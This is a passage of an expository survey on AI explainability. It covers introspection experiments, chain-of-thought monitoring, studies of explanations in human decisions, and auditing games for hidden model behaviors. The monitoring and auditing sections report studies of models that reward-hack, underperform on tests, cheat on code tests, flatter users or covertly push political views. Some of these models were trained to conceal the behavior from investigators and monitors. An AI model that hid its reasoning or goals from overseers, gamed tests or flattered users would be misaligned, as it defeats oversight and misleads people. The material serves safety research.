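A self-explanation is easier to check if it is a counterfactual, because researchers can run the model on the changed input and see whether its answer changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses this as its test of faithfulness. It separately measures how small the change is and how well it matches the evidence that people consider relevant, the second of which is a measure of plausibility.

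### Whether models can detect their own internal states

Good predictions don't show whether a model is reporting its internal state or making a well-informed guess. To find out, researchers can change the state and see whether the report changes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did this by adding a concept to the activations of several Claude models.

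Lindsey first made a steering vector for a particular word by recording a model's activations when asked to talk about that word and subtracting its average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector while it replied. A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent reply, reported an injected thought and named it correctly. It also had to report the thought before writing the word, since otherwise it could have inferred the word from its own text.

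Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials, at the layer and strength that worked best. Two controls make this more convincing than it may sound:

- When Lindsey injected nothing, the model didn't claim to detect a thought in any of 100 trials.
- When Lindsey injected the same vectors during unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, it didn't answer yes more often. The injections therefore weren't simply making it more agreeable.

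Failures were still far more common than successes. After Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then said that the ocean remained calm. Explaining the experiment to the model also helped a great deal. When Lindsey instead asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

Noticing a disturbance may also be easier than identifying it. When Lindsey injected random numbers, Opus 4.1 reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials, but the words it named followed no clear pattern. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a follow-up that told models half the trials would be controls, argues that this kind of detection doesn't depend on which concept researchers inject. Another follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), excludes replies in which the model seems to detect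 the object itself rather than a thought about it.

These experiments are evidence that a model does not invent everything it writes about its internal state. They are much weaker evidence that its explanations of its decisions are accurate. To explain why it refused a loan, a model would have to report which of many activations affected the decision and how, without a researcher first amplifying one of them. Lindsey also warns that even in successful trials, the model may invent details, such as a claim that the thought felt unnaturally intense.

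### When a model has to write its reasoning down

Most hint tests may understate how informative chains of thought can be, because a model can follow a hint like "the answer is B" without writing anything. If the hint were instead a long calculation whose result gave the correct letter, a model that couldn't do the calculation internally would have to write it out, and a reader would see it. The text should therefore be more informative on tasks that are too hard to do without written steps.

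This matters most for *monitoring*, in which a person or a second model reads the chain of thought for signs of misbehavior. A monitor needs only enough information to catch the problem, not a complete explanation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. The paper behind it, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Anthropic's finding that chains which left out the hint were longer doesn't necessarily contradict this, because Anthropic's questions didn't require a model to write anything in order to use the hint.

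Models also had trouble controlling how they wrote their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 models on instructions such as reasoning only in lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and did worse the longer they reasoned. Following a style rule is only a proxy for hiding a bad intention, but a model that can't avoid a few words would probably struggle to conceal a plan.

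However, these advantages may not last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had already warned that they could be fragile, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a November study by Wang and colleagues, identifies some of the causes. One is better *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure its success by *perplexity*:

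perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without a chain of thought, and that some changes to a model's architecture also improved this ability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that perplexity and this ability are strongly correlated. This may be because predicting text well sometimes requires working out an answer before the next token. Developers already want lower perplexity, so ordinary progress reduces the number of tasks for which a model has to write out its reasoning.

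Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling its chain of thought. In OpenAI's March study, however, reinforcement learning reduced one small open model's control by more than a factor of ten, so the effect seems to depend on the model or the type of training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neither control nor unwritten reasoning is a perfect measure of how easy a model is to monitor, but conclude that monitoring will become harder as models grow more intelligent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute likewise found, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected, so written reasoning is still useful evidence but less dependable than it was.

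A strong model can probably decide on a small loan from a few figures without writing out its reasoning, so its chain of thought is weak evidence of why it refused the loan. The chain of thought would be better evidence in a long fraud investigation, because the model can't easily keep track of hundreds of transactions without notes.

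## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

An explanation of an AI system's advice may help a bank employee, doctor or judge notice when the advice is wrong. But it may also persuade them to accept wrong advice they would otherwise have questioned. To find out which happens, researchers compare the decisions people make with and without explanations.

### What to compare explained advice with

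A literature review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Working alone, the surgeons were right 82.5% of the time. This rose to 87.7% when they saw an AI system's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map of the scan. The prediction accounted for 5.2 points of the six-point improvement. The further 0.8-point rise with the map was not statistically significant, so it may have been due to chance.

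An experiment that compares only people working alone with people given explained predictions can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decisionmaking*, Alufaisan and colleagues therefore argue for also comparing explained predictions with unexplained ones. A complete experiment also measures the AI working alone, because otherwise nobody can tell whether involving a person was worthwhile. When people and AI together do better than either alone, researchers call this *synergy* or complementary performance.

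Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked for synergy in earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. They found that in almost every case the AI would have done better without the person. Four of their examples are:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with explained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
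| Guessing someone's income category (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition (accuracy) | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Estimating property prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, online workers valued apartments with help from simple models. The models made mistakes that an attentive person might have corrected. For example, a model that used only two facts about each apartment valued one at $1.19 million when its actual price was $649,000. But on average, the workers would have done better to copy the model's estimate than to adjust it.

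The explanations could still be useful where a law requires a person to make the final decision, because an improvement from 51% to 75% is valuable there. But when the AI is much more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them follow it more often will improve their accuracy, including an explanation that doesn't help them recognize when the AI is wrong.

### Trust and overreliance

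Many studies measure trust instead of accuracy. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that explanations significantly increased people's trust in a game-playing AI and their acceptance of it. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, which means that differences in explainability account for only about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in trust. Most of the studies used questionnaires, which record how people feel about a system but not whether they follow it at the right times.

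Trust is warranted when people accept advice that is right and reject advice that is wrong. *Overreliance* means accepting advice that is wrong. Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice on 100 loan applications and is right about 80 of them. An employee accepts 72 of the 80 right recommendations and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 82 correct decisions. After the bank adds explanations, the employee accepts 76 of the right recommendations and rejects 6 of the wrong ones, which is still 82 correct decisions. The employee now accepts the AI's advice on 90 applications instead of 82, so a study that measured trust by how often people accept advice would count the explanations as a success, even though the decisions are no better.

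An experiment can detect overreliance only if the AI is sometimes wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations improved accuracy, but its participants saw only cases in which the advice was correct, so anyone who always followed it would have scored perfectly. The paper acknowledges that wrong advice could impair people's performance.

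### When people and AI are about equally accurate

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each had a chance to correct the other's mistakes and blindly following the AI wouldn't work well. Online workers judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed each version of each task.

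Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, meaning its estimated probability of being right. The rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually words that LIME had highlighted. For the LSAT, it was a short argument adapted from a test-preparation book or written in the same style. Participants learned after each item whether they had been right, and those who judged reviews could earn a bonus only by doing better than the AI.

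People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer and confidence raised this to 89%, and adding highlights explaining the AI's answer gave 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks compared with showing only the AI's answer and confidence.

The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, an explanation of the AI's answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, much as in the loan example. On the book reviews, people who saw explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this was because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there and learned to rely on it less.

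The confidence scores may have left little for the explanations to add. In each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 answers it was less confident about, so participants could use the scores to decide which answers to check more carefully. However, the raw scores didn't match how often the AI was right, and Bansal and colleagues had to correct them first. Explanations might be more useful for a system whose confidence scores are unreliable.

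Better explanations didn't solve the problem either. One of the researchers chose the most convincing phrases in each review by hand, but accuracy was not significantly higher than with LIME. Still, 70% of participants who saw these explanations on the beer reviews said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. Asking users whether an explanation helped is therefore a poor substitute for checking their decisions.

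### Explanations written to persuade

Language models can write explanations that are much more fluent than highlighted words. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these explanations lead to better decisions. The 320 participants each made 20 predictions about whether a student had passed a course or whether someone's income was above a certain level. All of them saw a table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was right roughly 70% of the time. Three quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

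The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. But people followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only its prediction. The extremely persuasive explanations had less effect, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off.

Marusich and colleagues also looked at right and wrong predictions separately. When participants saw only the prediction, they were fairly good at rejecting wrong ones. Explanations made them worse at this, because much of the increase in reliance was on wrong predictions. About 31% of participants who saw no explanation or a neutral one scored higher than the AI, compared with 23% of those who saw a persuasive one. That difference was not statistically significant, and Marusich and colleagues hadn't planned these comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than the main result.

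GPT-4o had to state its prediction first, so its explanations only justified answers it had already given. This may be why they did not help people find mistakes, since a fluent model can justify a wrong answer almost as easily as a right one.

### Experiments in which explanations helped

DARPA's Explainable AI program, which aimed to help end users decide when to trust a system, ran user studies with about 12,700 participants in total. Turek reports in a DARPA slide presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, that people preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for them to be useful, and the effort of understanding them could make performance worse. Turek also reports that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, but Bansal and colleagues found the opposite on two of their three tasks.

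One of the program's final studies suggests when this might happen. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) paired people with an AI helper in a small game built in the strategy video game StarCraft II. Players fought off waves of enemies and chose when to use the helper. The researchers had designed it to fail in about a third of the waves, according to hidden rules. Under one rule, it stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers.

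Participants played alone, then with the helper, and then with the helper after studying explanations of its actions. The explanations named the conditions that led to each action, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the map. Performance and understanding improved after participants studied the explanations, but there was no evidence of significant improvement in either before that. Participants became better at choosing when to use the helper, and some learned to lure enemies out of the bottom left so that the helper would keep fighting.

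The helper's failures followed consistent rules, so a player who learned a rule from these explanations could apply it in the next wave. A word highlighted in one beer review is of little use in judging the next one. The StarCraft players also had far more help, as experimenters guided them through the explanations and had them read several aloud and reflect on what they meant.

The study has weaknesses as evidence that explanations improve decisions in general. The explanations always came last, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The faults were artificial, and a real system's mistakes may not follow any rule short enough to explain. An earlier version of the game was so complicated that players couldn't understand the helper after an hour with the explanations. Even in the final version, some players understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would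 fail that way.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) also found a benefit from explanations. In the study, 48 people without legal expertise decided whether to parole prisoners in realistic but partly invented cases. They decided alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart showing how ethnically biased the AI was. With the chart, their decisions were less biased by sex and ethnicity than when they decided alone, and slightly fairer than with only the recommendation.

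However, Daish and colleagues had produced the bias figures with a random number generator, so the charts can't have helped by giving people accurate information about the AI. They may have helped by reminding people to watch for bias. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's point that an explanation can improve decisions without being faithful. If a reminder is enough, a bank could give its employees one without explaining its model.

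### Why the meta-analyses seem to disagree

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many experiments. The experiments score people in different ways, so researchers convert each result to a common scale:

g = (average score in one group − average score in the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. If it is 10 points on a test, g = 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

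Three analyses from 2026 seem to reach different conclusions about explanations. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies and found that explanations add little to AI advice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers on people working with generative AI. In their results, explanations go with larger improvements. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that the results of explained advice differ according to whether people learn the right answer after each decision. But the three analyses make different comparisons:

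| Comparison | Average difference (g) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Person with explained AI, against person alone | +0.52 | Haag |
| Person with explained AI, against person with unexplained AI | +0.09 | Haag |
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.53 | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.35 | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Person with explained AI and feedback, against the better of the two alone | +0.30 | Berger and colleagues |
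| Person with explained AI but no feedback, against the better of the two alone | −0.31 | Berger and colleagues |

Only Haag's figure of 0.09 isolates the effect of explanations, because it compares groups within the same study that did the same task with the same AI. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, it would be a gain of 0.9 points. Even this may be too high, because the effect was larger in studies with a higher risk of bias. The average was 0.28 in the studies that Haag judged to be at high risk, for example because of how they assigned people to groups or chose which results to report. It was 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05, which is not statistically significant, in those at low risk. The kind of explanation made no significant difference, with averages of 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

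Vaccaro and colleagues compared different experiments and found that people gained more over working alone in those where the AI gave explanations than in those where it didn't. That could happen even if explanations had no effect. Suppose ten experiments use a strong AI, which improves people's performance by 0.8, and ten use a weak AI, which improves it by 0.2. If eight of the strong systems and two of the weak ones provide explanations, the average gain is 0.68 with explanations and 0.32 without them, a difference due entirely to the strength of the AI.

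Vaccaro and colleagues give some reason to suspect an effect of this kind, because they found that people gained much more when the AI alone was better than the person alone. They call their analysis of explanations exploratory and say that it doesn't establish causes. It also concerns improvement over the person alone, not synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues' study covers generative AI, whose explanations might be more useful than the mostly older kinds in Haag's study. But Marusich and colleagues compared a language model's predictions with and without explanations in one experiment and found no significant gain in accuracy from the explanations.

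The overall pattern seems fairly stable. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 370 results from 74 studies, mostly of older systems, the same three researchers had found that people with AI did better than people alone (+0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (−0.23). The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to fall short of the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. AI help therefore improves people's performance most on tasks that the AI would do better alone.

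Berger and colleagues reanalyzed those 74 studies and argue that the results were too pessimistic, because most of the studies gave participants no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only ten gave participants the right answer after each decision. Among results with explanations, those with this feedback showed synergy on average, and those without it showed the opposite. This makes sense in principle, because people who never find out whether the AI was right can't learn which kinds of explanation accompany its mistakes.

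But this also compares different studies, none of which gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The positive figure comes from only 24 results, and its range of uncertainty includes zero. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, participants received feedback and did better with the AI than either people or the AI alone, but they did just as well without explanations, so the explanations didn't cause the synergy. Marusich and colleagues also gave feedback, and explanations still didn't improve accuracy. Feedback may help people work with AI, but it doesn't seem to be enough to make explanations useful.

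### How few papers test explanations on people

These experiments are a small part of the field. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. Suh and colleagues checked these by hand and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation method on people.

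The true share is probably higher, as the 11% in the survey *Position* suggests. Suh and colleagues didn't check the other 18,001 papers, and some of those may describe a user study only in the main text. They point out that the share would be only 7% even if their search had missed nine out of ten such studies.

Many of the 128 studies also provide weak evidence. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts. Others asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them compare its explanation with an obviously worse one, neither of which can show whether anyone made a better decision.

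### Reducing overreliance

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's advice. If an employee assesses a loan application first, the AI's explanation can't influence that assessment, and any disagreement shows that the application needs a second look. Suppose the employee is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In every 100 yes-or-no decisions, they will agree on the right answer in about 56, agree on the wrong one in about 6, and disagree in about 38. But the employee still has to assess every application and then resolve the disagreements. Some people may also stick to their first answer out of stubbornness and reject good advice.

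Another remedy is to give people explanations that take less effort to check than doing the task themselves. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, participants had to read the whole review to check whether a highlighted phrase represented it. That took about 17 seconds and was the task itself, so it was easier to accept the highlight. A Lean proof, by contrast, can be checked automatically.

Loan decisions fall somewhere between the two. If the AI recommends refusing a loan because of "three missed payments since March", the employee can check the applicant's record and reject the advice if the payments arrived on time. The employee can't check an explanation like "debt contributed 60%" in the same way. Even if the applicant did miss the payments, the employee still has to judge whether that justifies a refusal in this case.

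Bansal and colleagues varied the explanation according to the AI's confidence. They explained only the AI's answer when confidence was high, and added the case for the alternative when it was low. This made people less likely to follow the AI when it was uncertain, as intended, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy, which also depends on whether people who doubt the AI's answer can work out the right one.

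Simple warnings may be about as effective as explanations. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bo and colleagues that tested several ways of helping people decide when to rely on a language model. A disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to improve their judgment. Other measures reduced overreliance but slowed decisions.

Feedback is harder to provide at work than in an experiment. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Berger and colleagues warn that people learn poorly from delayed or unreliable feedback. The bank could have employees practice on old loans with known outcomes, but those loans went only to people it had approved.

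## Whether explanations reveal faults and teach people

Explanations could be worth having even if they rarely improve individual decisions. A developer might use them to find a fault before anyone relies on a model, and they might show an expert something new that the model learned from its data. But some philosophers think thorough testing is the better way to find faults, and that people worry too much about opacity.

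### The case for relying on tests

The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilizes mood. Experience and clinical trials can establish that a treatment works without establishing why. Explanations have also sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but trials eventually proved them wrong.

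London accepts that engineers should be able to explain why a bridge will stand, because they understand the causes almost completely. Medicine has far less causal knowledge, and doctors' own judgments are often opaque too. A hospital that chooses a readable model over a more accurate opaque one may miss illnesses it could have caught. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". He would prefer regulators to approve each system only for tasks on which it has proved accurate, compare it with standard care in trials, and keep checking it once doctors use it.

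He thinks the asthma case supports this view, because the danger came from using the pneumonia model for a task nobody had tested it on. That seems right, but the researchers noticed the danger only because a readable model showed them the pattern.

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) disputes both that there is a "black box problem" and that it matters. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms and so is hard to use in solving the problems that led people to demand it. An auditor who suspects racial discrimination, for example, can compare refusal rates between groups without first deciding what would make the model interpretable.

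Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend interpretability against the charge of lethal prejudice. Grote takes a more limited position in *The Allure of Simplicity*, arguing that opacity in medicine is a problem insofar as it may stop people from making sure that a model works on new patients, or from combining a doctor's judgment with the model's output as well as possible.

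### The x-ray model that recognized hospitals

A model can pass its tests for the wrong reason and then fail elsewhere. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest x-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health. On new x-rays from the same two hospitals, it had an AUC (the chance of ranking a random pneumonia case above a random x-ray without pneumonia) of 0.931. On x-rays from a group of hospitals in Indiana, its AUC was 0.815.

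Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai x-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a program could do well by looking at nothing except where an x-ray came from. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia cases, and the NIH supplied about 80% of the other x-rays. If we pick one of each at random and rank Mount Sinai's x-rays higher:

Pneumonia case from Mount Sinai, other x-ray from the NIH (correct): 0.91 × 0.80 ≈ 0.73
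Both from the same place (a tie, which counts as half): 0.91 × 0.20 + 0.09 × 0.80 ≈ 0.25
AUC ≈ 0.73 + 0.25/2 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 on their test data by predicting pneumonia only from which hospital an x-ray came from. A network could easily do the same, because one that they trained to identify the source of an x-ray was right for more than 99.9% of those from Mount Sinai and the NIH. The pneumonia network also did much worse when they tested it on each hospital separately than on both together, because recognizing the hospital doesn't help when all the x-rays come from the same one. Its AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

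They then built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each place. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test data. When it was ten times as common at one, the network did better on its own test data but not in Indiana.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found a similar problem in models for detecting COVID-19, which lost half their predictive performance on x-rays from new hospital systems. Models trained on data from a single region, which the researchers had expected to contain fewer misleading patterns, also did badly elsewhere.

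These results are a good reason to distrust tests on data from the same hospitals that supplied the training data. They are compatible with London's view that developers should test each system on several data sets that reflect the variety of real settings. Zech and colleagues found the drop in performance by testing at outside hospitals. But someone has to think of the right test and have the data for it. An explanation would be most valuable if it pointed to a fault that nobody had thought to test for.

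### Faults that the user doesn't suspect

Explanations have sometimes revealed faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image classifier was identifying wolves by the snow in the background. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations also reveal faults when the user does not know what to look for.

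The researchers planted misleading signals in photographs of dogs and in x-rays of hands and knees. In the hand x-rays, which models use to estimate how far a child's bones have developed, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every image in the "pre-puberty" category. Other versions used stripes or a blurred background as the signal. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the signal to other images made it switch to the category linked to that signal more than 85% of the time.

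Attribution maps usually highlighted the tag when an image contained it and the model relied on it. They were much less useful for the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag when a model didn't rely on it, so a user who saw it highlighted could wrongly conclude that the model was faulty.

On hand x-rays without the tag, three of the four attribution methods gave maps for the faulty model that looked only weakly similar to a sound model's. A developer who has only one model couldn't notice this difference, because they would have no other maps to compare. Even if they did notice it, they would have to guess the cause, because a map of an image without the tag can't highlight the tag.

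Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants received a warning about possible misleading signals, and others didn't. One of the explanations came from TCAV, which measures how strongly an output depends on a concept that the user has chosen. These were the median ratings:

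| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Without the warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV led people to rate it a point lower than the sound one, so the explanations may have made them hesitate. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and we can't tell from the ratings how many people worked out what was wrong. TCAV is also of limited use for finding unexpected faults, since someone has to choose a concept before TCAV can test it.

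*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents the more optimistic view that some post-hoc explanations may be able to reveal unsuspected signals, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as detection, because an explanation can contain evidence of a fault that a person would miss.

### Searching a model for hidden behavior

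In an *auditing game*, researchers train a model to have a hidden behavior, and people who don't know what it is try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which Anthropic's researchers trained a language model to pursue *reward hacking*, which means getting high scores in ways its developers didn't intend, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that looked for the objective found it.

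One technique from that research was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to withhold information when it replies as the assistant may still reveal it when it writes as someone else. Questioning doesn't always work, though. In another game that year, access to inputs and outputs alone wasn't enough to identify the models that were deliberately doing badly on tests.

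Games with people are hard to repeat, because a team can't play again once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it different tools to see which helped most. They built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some flattered every user, while others subtly favored Russia's interests in policy discussions or gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. The researchers trained half the models on example conversations showing the behavior and half on documents describing it. They then trained all of them not to admit to the behavior, using a more effective method for some than for others.

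The investigator could always chat with the model. At the end, it made ten guesses, and a second model judged whether any of them was right. Chatting alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used another model to write a large and varied set of prompts:

- Asking the model to continue ordinary text, outside the chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0%.
- Having it write the user's messages raised the rate to 53.2%.
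- Choosing the first words of its reply and letting it continue raised the rate to 51.6%.

None of these requires access to the model's activations. Tools that do, such as sparse autoencoders and steering, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training in concealment. With the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse using these tools than by chatting alone. Steering the models toward honesty did particularly badly, with a success rate of 22.3% overall, because it often made them admit to faults they didn't have and sent the investigator after false leads.

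Internal tools sometimes helped the investigator find behaviors that chatting missed. In one version of a model trained to be skeptical of laws regulating AI, the investigator found the skepticism in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder as well. The autoencoder had picked out features related to AI regulation and criticism of government, so the investigator knew what to ask about. But with two of the prompting tools, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

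In another case, the model was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The autoencoder identified a relevant feature, for the format of programming contest problems, but the investigator didn't use it and asked general questions about puzzles and code instead. Like the participants who saw attribution maps, the investigator had evidence of a fault but couldn't interpret it.

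A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, might make better use of such clues. The planted behaviors may also have been easier to find than ones that arise by accident, because narrow training can leave clear traces inside a model. Even so, for models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger concealment training, no tool beat chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. If a developer finds nothing with these tools, that is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden behaviors.

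### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do in new cases. Mayne and colleagues found that a language model's explanations gave other models some help in predicting its behavior. A Google DeepMind group that includes the interpretability researcher Been Kim studied whether human chess experts could learn ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person.

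Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, first searched for concepts inside the program. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. They recorded its activations along the continuation it preferred (z⁺) and along a worse one (z⁻), and looked for a list of weights v, most of them zero, such that at every step:

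v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Such a list represents something that the preferred plan increases, such as how active the pieces are. Reversing the inequality finds lists that represent things the plan avoids, such as losing a piece.

To test whether each concept could be taught, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether that version chose the stronger version's moves in new positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. To find ideas that were new to people, they kept only the concepts that patterns from AlphaZero's games could represent better than patterns from human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

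Four grandmasters took part in the study described in Schut and colleagues' 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to find the best move in puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept.

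| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left Black's king vulnerable, which allowed White to sacrifice the queen later for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster called the move "clever" after seeing the analysis. This player had solved none of the first four puzzles on that concept, but solved two of the four new ones.

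The preprint also describes a failure with one concept, which involved gaining space on the board instead of immediately winning back lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected it in a later one because the opponent could try to keep the extra material. Players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but chose another, so the scores may understate what they had learned.

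The players may instead have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier, or because the first set encouraged them to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues think such experienced players would be less susceptible to that influence, but they had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions. They did make that comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned faster from positions chosen for a concept than from random ones. They describe the human study as a proof of concept.

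An answer counted as correct if it matched the move AlphaZero chose, so the scores are evidence that the players became better at predicting AlphaZero. Only their comments suggest that they understood why its moves were good.

### Physics that physicists can't follow

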